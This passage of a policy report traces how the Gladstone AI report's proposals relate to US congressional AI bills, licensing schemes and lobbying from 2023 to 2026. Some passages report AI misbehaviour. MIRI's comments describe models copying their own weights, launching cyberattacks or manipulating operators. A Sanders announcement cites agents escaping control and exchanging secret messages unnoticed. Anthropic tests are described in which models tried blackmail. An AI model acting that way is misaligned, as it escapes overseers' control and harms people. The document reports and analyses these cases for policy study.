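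Others may have known about the report but not needed it. This is the best explanation for the most active members, because their own sources are on record. Lieu was already worried, Blumenthal could question former employees of the labs, and the four senators had a long list of warnings from government agencies. Citing Gladstone would have given their colleagues little new information, and they would have had to explain what the firm was.

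A member might also have read the report and chosen not to cite it. Supporters of regulation had a plausible motive, since opponents could have used Gladstone's most extreme ideas against them. Romney and his colleagues stressed that their rules would apply only to the largest and most advanced models and must not keep new companies out of the market. Citing a report that suggested banning some training runs, and possibly jailing people who published model weights, could have made those assurances harder to believe.

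There is no direct evidence that anyone avoided citing the report. Mace and the witnesses who agreed with her, its natural opponents, could have helped their case by quoting those same proposals, but they argued at length against much milder rules without using Gladstone's as a warning. This also suggests that avoidance was not the main reason for the lack of citations. No member dismissed the report by name in that discussion, in the April letter or in the Roll Call interviews.

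Staff members could say which explanation is right for their own offices. An aide might have read the report, used it in a private memo, or deleted a mention of it from a draft of the April letter, and none of this would appear in a hearing transcript. Outsiders can't use the Freedom of Information Act to request such papers from Congress, which is exempt. A request to the State Department, which the act covers, could show whether officials sent the report to any committee and whether anyone in Congress replied.

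## How close did bills in Congress come to the report's proposals?

Members of Congress could have used Gladstone's ideas without naming their source, so their proposals need to be compared with the report. But a resemblance is only weak evidence of influence, because the report's central idea had reached Congress at least six months before its release.

### Licensing before the Gladstone report

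In September 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for AI legislation. The first of its five parts was a licensing system run by an independent oversight body, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), companies that built sophisticated models, or models for high-risk uses, would have to register with that body. People could sue companies for harm, and the government would limit exports of AI technology to hostile countries.

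Gladstone later asked for licensing, liability and export controls, as the two senators had. But the senators set no compute threshold and proposed no ban on training. Their idea of harm was also broader and more everyday. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) mentions privacy violations, deepfakes and the protection of children. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

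Sam Altman of OpenAI had already suggested a licensing agency to the same two senators' subcommittee that May, and CSET's executive director had raised the idea with a House committee in June. The only link on record between that subcommittee and the Gladstone report is that Harris and colleagues cite written testimony that Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the subcommittee in July 2023. They cite it as evidence of the dangers, not as a source for their licensing proposal.

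### The four senators' framework

Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King came closer to Gladstone's technical design in the proposal they attached to their April 2024 letter. It covered models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and were either general-purpose or meant for work in bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators took the 10²⁶ threshold from Biden's executive order.

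A developer would have to notify the oversight body before training such a model, build in safeguards and protect the model from theft. Before release, the model would have to pass an evaluation and the developer would need a license. Companies that sold or rented out very large amounts of computing power would have to report it and check who their customers were.

The license would also determine how widely a developer could share the model. A developer could publish the weights of a low-risk model, but might have to restrict a riskier one to vetted customers or limited public use. Gladstone wanted officials to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights.

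The senators left open who would enforce their proposed rules. Their first option was a body drawn from several agencies, like the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks. The others were the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency, which was the only option that resembled the agency Gladstone wanted.

Romney said in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a release from Senator Jack Reed's office, that he and his colleagues had spent "the last several months" on the framework. The Gladstone report had been public for only five weeks, so they must have started before it came out.

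In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, turned the framework into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The table compares the framework and the bill with Gladstone's plan.

| | Gladstone report | April 2024 framework | December 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Set by the regulator; example tiers start at 10²³ | 10²⁶, with regular review | 10²⁶; Commerce suggests changes to Congress at least every two years |
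| Licensing | Before training and before release | Notice before training, license before release | No license; Commerce can review a model and block its release |
| Training ban | Above an upper threshold | None | None |
| Open weights | Consider outlawing for powerful models | Allowed if the model's license permits | Same review as any other release |
| Liability | Civil and criminal | None stated | Fines and prison for breaking the rules, but no new liability for harm |
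| Agency | New agency for frontier AI | Four options | New office in the Commerce Department |
| Risks covered | Weaponization and loss of control | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear | The same four, plus radiological |

On the usual estimate of its training compute, GPT-4 was in the tier that Gladstone's example would have banned, but well below the senators' threshold. Reed's office said the framework applied only to models "still yet to be developed." The senators therefore avoided the objection in *On the Gladstone Report* to banning models already on the market.

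### Misuse without loss of control

The framework differed most from the Gladstone report in the risks it covered. The senators' evaluation would test only whether a model had enough safeguards against the four weapons risks. A model that deceived its developers or resisted being switched off could still get a license if it passed on those four. The senators described their framework as an addition to proposals about other risks.

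The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) criticized this gap in a response to Romney's office on 17 May, the last day for comments. MIRI called the framework "an excellent first step" but wanted it to cover what AI companies call model autonomy. Its examples were a model that launches a cyberattack to get more resources, copies its own weights to another location, or manipulates the people operating it. Any of these could happen even if the user was well informed and meant no harm.

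For that reason, MIRI wanted developers to test for autonomy during training as well as before release. A license for release comes too late if a model causes harm while its developer is still training or testing it, as happened at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The framework required safeguards during development, but only against the four weapons risks.

MIRI admitted that its request would be hard to carry out. Experts can test for misuse by choosing some dangerous tasks and seeing whether the model helps a person do them. Testing for autonomy would require them to establish everything the model can do, and nobody knew how to tell when they had succeeded. Gladstone's licensing agency would have faced the same problem.

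MIRI also expected the 10²⁶ threshold to become too high. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years after the framework came out, a developer could match a model at the threshold with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations and have no obligations to the government. MIRI wanted the regulator to have the power to change the threshold quickly.

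The Gladstone report warns that users can cheaply strip safety features from open-weight models, and MIRI shared that worry. MIRI wanted officials to assess an open model as though it had never had any safety training. MIRI also shared the report's concern about loss of control, but its five-page response does not cite the report.

### What the bill kept and dropped

The five senators introduced their bill on 19 December 2024. It kept the 10²⁶ threshold and the focus on weapons, and required developers to meet security standards that would protect their models' weights. It also settled who would be in charge by assigning the job to an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, which would have a Senate-confirmed leader and up to $50 million to carry out the act.

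The senators dropped the license. Instead, developers would test their own models with a test designed by the new office and send in the results. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, calls this a "take-home test." The new office would have 90 days to review a model and could block its release if the safeguards were too weak. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

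Hassan's office described the bill's approach as a "presumption of approval." A company could release a model unless the government objected, whereas the April framework required the government's approval first. The bill did not expressly require the company to wait for the review to finish, although the department could set timelines by regulation. MIRI had asked for outside audits because labs should not grade "their own homework," but the bill had the labs do the testing themselves.

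The bill also dropped the notice before training. Owners of data centers that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second would still have to report the centers' locations. At its theoretical maximum, a center of that size would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than twelve days. Officials would therefore know where a company could train a covered model, but the bill gave them no right to know when it was training one.

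The bill included penalties, which the framework did not. A person who knowingly released a blocked model could go to prison for up to ten years, and companies that broke the rules faced fines of up to $1 million a day. These penalties brought the bill closer to Gladstone's plan than the framework was.

The bill moved further from the report's proposals on loss of control. Its text barred the office from requiring developers to use the office's evaluations to test for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Congress would have had to change the law before officials could demand the autonomy tests MIRI wanted. Americans for Responsible Innovation still praised the bill as a safeguard against "misuse and misalignment" (MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*). The provision closest to addressing misalignment required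 the office to study unforeseen risks every two years. Romney's December statement nearly repeated his April sentence about risks to national security "and our humanity at large," but left out the reference to humanity.

The bill does not mention Gladstone. Its findings say the State Department had warned about AI and weapons, but the senators copied that passage almost word for word from their April letter, where the source was the advisory board's report.

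The bill had no realistic chance of passing. The senators introduced it fifteen days before the 118th Congress ended, when all unfinished bills lapse, and Romney was about to retire. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct. Romney had presented it as a starting point for the next Congress and the incoming Trump administration.

### Bills on parts of the plan, 2025 and 2026

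Hawley and Blumenthal went further on loss of control in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers take part in an Energy Department testing program before releasing advanced systems. The program would cover both risk categories in the Gladstone report, weaponization and loss of control.

Other members took up narrower problems. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, includes a bill from Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Richard Durbin that would make developers liable for harm their systems cause. Another bill, from Representative Jay Obernolte and Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect employees who report AI security problems. Employees like these spoke to Gladstone anonymously. Several bills would tighten export controls on chips or chipmaking equipment.

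One bill on the list, from the Wyoming Republican Cynthia Lummis, would protect some developers from lawsuits if they met certain conditions. Gladstone had proposed similar protection, but only for developers that accepted much stricter regulation. None of these bills had passed either chamber by mid-June 2026.

That summer, Congress also considered emergency powers. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions bipartisan legislation that raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems, which Gladstone had wanted officials to be able to do in a crisis.

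In June, OpenAI proposed a stronger federal center for testing frontier models and a national law that would be based on recent state rules and override the states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes the proposal without mentioning a license.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, released a much stricter bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

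This bill comes closer than the others to Gladstone's plan as a whole. It includes a new agency, advance approval, criminal penalties, export controls and international agreements, and it is mainly about loss of control. It goes further than Gladstone's plan because its ban is permanent, while Gladstone's agency could have raised the compute limit.

The report's ban relies on a compute threshold, while Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence by what a system can do. Under the Act, a superintelligent system either matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition doesn't go out of date when training methods improve. But as MIRI pointed out in 2024, developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, so a company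 might break the law without knowing it. With a compute threshold, the company can know before training whether a model would be over the limit.

The definition may also cover too much. The bill would ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as an ability to deceive people. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argued that AI already in use has such traits. Gladstone's example of a training ban had drawn much the same objection.

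Neither the September announcement of Sanders and Casar's superintelligence bill nor the bill's official summary mentions Gladstone. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders), cites recent events. It says that AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped human control and hacked other companies, and that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet in July and exchanged secret messages for nearly two weeks before the company noticed. It also quotes the companies' promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. When Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centers that March, they cited the 2023 open letter calling for a pause and remarks by AI executives (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

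Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on milder rules (Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but told Roll Call he wanted "a more measured approach."

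### The White House accord and Amodei's plan

The White House chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September, six days after Sanders and Casar released their bill, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Six of them later agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The voluntary measures Gladstone had proposed as a fallback included a pause at 10²⁶ operations.

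Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause.

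The power to block training is close to the proposal that Greg Allen thought in 2024 the government was extremely unlikely to adopt. Gladstone's version would stop every company at the same amount of compute, while Amodei's would depend on how risky the training was. The resemblance could easily be due more to Amodei than to Gladstone, whose report had cited Amodei's warnings to the Senate.

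## Did the authors reach Congress by other routes?

Mark Beall, one of the Gladstone report's three authors, tried to reach members of Congress through elections. On 11 March 2024, the day the report came out, he launched a super PAC called Americans for AI Safety. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on election campaigns, but it cannot give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

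### Americans for AI Safety

The group told TIME that it wanted to make AI safety "a key issue in the 2024 elections" and get a law passed by the end of that year. It said it aimed to raise millions of dollars but did not disclose who had promised it money. Beall told VentureBeat that he had secured the first investments and planned a national campaign to educate voters. As far as he knew, no one had started a super PAC for AI safety before.

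Beall's co-founder, Brendan Steinhauser, was a Republican consultant who had worked on school choice and in the early Tea Party movement. That background could help with Republican offices, which would be least likely to support a new licensing agency. Beall stressed that the group was bipartisan. He asked Congress only for a "first law" that would lead to a flexible, long-term approach, which was much vaguer than the plan he had just co-written.

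Several searches found no Federal Election Commission filing under the name Americans for AI Safety. A group generally has to register with the commission and report its finances if it raises or spends more than $1,000 a year on federal elections. Americans for AI Safety may have filed under another name or never raised enough to be required to register, so its income and spending remain unknown. It missed its main goal, since Congress passed no law on frontier AI safety in 2024.

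Steinhauser later founded the Alliance for Secure AI. The wiki article *Alliance for Secure AI* describes the group's opposition in 2025 to a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In March 2026, the group launched a website that tracks jobs lost partly to AI.

### Did the super PAC compromise the report?

Jeremie Harris had answered suspicion about the shared launch date by saying that Beall's group was independent of Gladstone. That may well be true, but Beall very probably chose the date to benefit from the publicity. TIME's exclusive included a statement from the super PAC, so someone in the group must have been in touch with the magazine before the report was public. Beall also linked his group to the report himself, telling VentureBeat that Gladstone had done "a great service with its academic paper" and that the real work was now beginning.

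Beall was probably planning the super PAC while his colleagues were finishing the report. He had investors by 11 March and, according to VentureBeat, was still Gladstone's chief executive in January 2024, a month before the firm delivered the report.

None of this shows that the super PAC influenced the findings. The State Department had paid for the work, most of the research was over by then, and Beall had worried about AI for years. But Harris had presented Gladstone as neutral, and when the report was published, one of its three authors was running a group that wanted Congress to act on the problem the report described. A congressional aide had good reason to read the recommendations as the work of people who wanted a law and to check the evidence carefully, though that doesn't make any of the evidence false.

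### Gladstone's meetings with congressional offices

As far as the public record shows, Gladstone's early briefings were for the executive branch. Jeremie Harris mentioned cabinet secretaries and working-level staff to GZERO, all in the president's administration, and named no member or committee of Congress. TIME's account of the briefings doesn't mention Congress either.

The first clear evidence of contact with Congress comes from the firm's next major report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, which Jeremie and Edouard Harris published in April 2025. They wrote that during the previous year they had spoken to "dozens of Congressional offices" to learn where the Overton window was (the range of policies that politicians could support without seeming extreme) and how far it would have to move.

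These meetings were partly research into what Congress would accept, but the offices must also have heard something about the brothers' concerns. The Harrises did not name the offices or say whether they met members or only staff. Congress has 535 voting members plus its committees, so dozens of offices could include most of the people active on AI or very few.

One of their interviews suggests that their earlier warnings had not reached most legislators. A former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, told them that legislators would want to "shut this all down" if they knew how compromised one lab might be. The brothers explained that he meant moving the most sensitive research out of insecure companies, not closing the labs. He evidently thought most legislators still didn't know, although the Gladstone report had made much the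 same accusation about security a year before.

### From licensing to a race with China

The new report was about whether the government should run a secret national project to build superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at every task. As in 2024, TIME broke the story in an exclusive, this time about how exposed American AI data centers are to Chinese spying. The public version has passages blacked out, so some readers had presumably received a fuller one.

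The authors again relied heavily on interviews. In 2024 the most striking accounts had come from worried lab employees. This time the brothers also quoted intelligence professionals and visited data centers with former special forces operators to assess the sites' security. They concluded that the Chinese government had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab. Data centers depended on Chinese-made parts that an adversary could use for spying or sabotage, and replacing those suppliers would take years.

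They accepted that superintelligence might not arrive soon, but argued for acting early because new facilities and chip designs take so long that nobody could add good security at the last minute. The government might therefore have to start building a secure data center within months, before it knew whether it would need one. If it turned out not to need one, it would have wasted a lot of money, but if it waited and superintelligence did arrive, the United States might have to develop it on equipment that China had already compromised.

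The Harrises had earlier imagined the government as a regulator that would license private companies, but they now discussed a project that it would back or even own. They wrote that work on controlling AI had to be balanced against "an imperative for speed" because Chinese labs were serious rivals. They also wanted the project to work closely with operations to disrupt similar efforts by adversaries.

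The brothers still feared losing control of AI, which they listed as one of four main problems, and warned that superintelligence might turn out to be uncontrollable. This is a problem for a national project, since tighter security would not help if the danger came from the AI itself. The brothers said that officials would have to consider the evidence on control when deciding what to build and when. They discussed the same conflict between beating China and keeping control with the podcast host Nathan Labenz, along with the danger of concentrating so much power in one project, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*.

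The authors also now described the 2024 work differently. In the new introduction, they focused mainly on what lab insiders had said about stolen models and poor security, rather than on the licensing agency. They wrote that insiders had described foreign states "regularly" stealing model weights, although the 2024 report had said only that some thefts might already have succeeded. They thought most labs had improved their security somewhat since then, but not enough.

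Part of the new agenda came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the relationship with China and advise it. In November 2024 the commission recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. The Harrises cited that recommendation as a reason to work out how such a project might succeed or fail. Gladstone was now responding to a proposal already before Congress, whereas in 2024 it had asked Congress to take up Gladstone's own plan.

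### Beall's testimony in June 2025

Two months later, on 25 June 2025, Beall testified to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, alongside Jack Clark of Anthropic and the defense analyst Thomas Mahnken. By then Beall was president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit that lobbies on advanced AI. The chairman, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, introduced him as a founder of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center who had also "co-founded Gladstone AI to focus on frontier model security."

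Nobody mentioned the 2024 report at the hearing, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Beall's written testimony doesn't mention it either. His biography on the Federation of American Scientists website calls it "a seminal report," so he doesn't seem to have been hiding it. He may have thought his time in the Pentagon would impress this committee more.

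Beall told the members that the United States was in two races, the familiar one with China for commercial and military advantage and another toward superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time." In the written version, Beall (2025) said that this second race "cannot be won – only survived," and that the two countries might need a treaty. He was more careful when he spoke, leaving out that line and the word "treaty" and suggesting "a narrow dialogue with China" if uncontrollable systems seemed close. He also replaced or dropped the written text's three uses of "existential."

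He urged Congress to set up a classified program to test AI systems for "loss of control risk and weaponization risk," the same two categories the Gladstone report used. He also asked how capable a dangerous model must be before publishing it openly is unacceptable, since Chinese developers could download the weights and run them on chips they already had. But he did not ask for a licensing agency or a limit on training, and he called for "deregulation and acceleration" to get American AI into use.

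Two members followed up with Beall on loss of control. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, said his testimony made clear that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats. Beall had avoided the word "superintelligence" in his opening statement, so she or her staff had probably read his written testimony. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether a failure in any country, including the United States, could produce an AI that acted independently of every government. Her time ran out, so she asked for written answers.

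Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked what "red line" the United States must not let China cross. Beall said that the danger would start once an AI system could build its own successors, and that the government needed to be testing systems before then. Moran agreed. Earlier, he had repeated two of Beall's recommendations, a bill to stop China from renting restricted chips through cloud services and action on open models. This is the clearest public example of a member adopting advice from one of the report's authors, although Moran inaccurately described the second problem as China getting information from "open-source documents."

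The discussion was very different from the one at the House hearing of March 2024, where nobody talked about AI escaping human control. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described a level of awareness that would have been unthinkable only months earlier. Mowshowitz was also encouraged, and in *Congress Asks Better Questions* he praised Beall's closing warning that AI might make people "not just unemployed, but unemployable."

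Beall deserves only part of the credit for the change. Raja Krishnamoorthi had shown his clip from *The Matrix* and announced a bill on AGI safety before any witness spoke. He and the Florida Republican Neal Dunn then questioned Clark about experiments in which Anthropic's models had tried to blackmail people or let them die. Because Anthropic had published these tests of its own products, members could ask about concrete results, which they could not do with Gladstone's anonymous interviews.

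Fear of AI didn't necessarily make members of Congress want to slow down. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many" of his colleagues. He concluded that America had to win, and asked Clark and Mahnken whether too much attention to safety would get in the way. Clark compared safety to airbags and seat belts, which help companies sell cars. Mahnken said too much attention to safety could "absolutely" slow the country down.

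### Lobbying in 2026

Beall spoke to members of Congress again on 16 April 2026, at a House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), an article on the California Democrat's website, Beall warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not deal with key national security concerns. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction." Members were worried about Anthropic's recent announcement of its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities.

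The AI Policy Network gives Beall a more regular route to Congress than hearings do. Jeffrey Starr raised $100,000 for it on the funding site Manifund. He wrote that much of its work was about the risk of losing control of AI (Starr, in *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*). It has hired an outside lobbying firm, Skyline Capitol, and Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* lists $130,000 across four filings.

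The AI Policy Network's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which Starr signed in April, lists "uncontrolled superintelligence" among the subjects the group's lobbyists raised in both chambers. They lobbied on Hawley and Blumenthal's bill to test advanced systems, the bill to protect AI whistleblowers, and several bills on chip exports. They also sought federal money for research on aligning and controlling AI. All of these overlap with the Gladstone report's aims, though other people wrote the bills.

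The filing lists six lobbyists, including a former deputy chief of staff to Blumenthal. Beall is not one of them, although his biography says he directs the group's dealings with Congress. Both can be true because the law generally requires organizations to list only employees who spend at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying.

Another of the six, the former Utah Republican congressman Chris Stewart, helped build a much larger version of what Beall had attempted in 2024. He and Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, founded Public First Action in November 2025 to support candidates who favor AI safety rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. By the end of June 2026 it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios's *AI safeguards group Public First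 Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).
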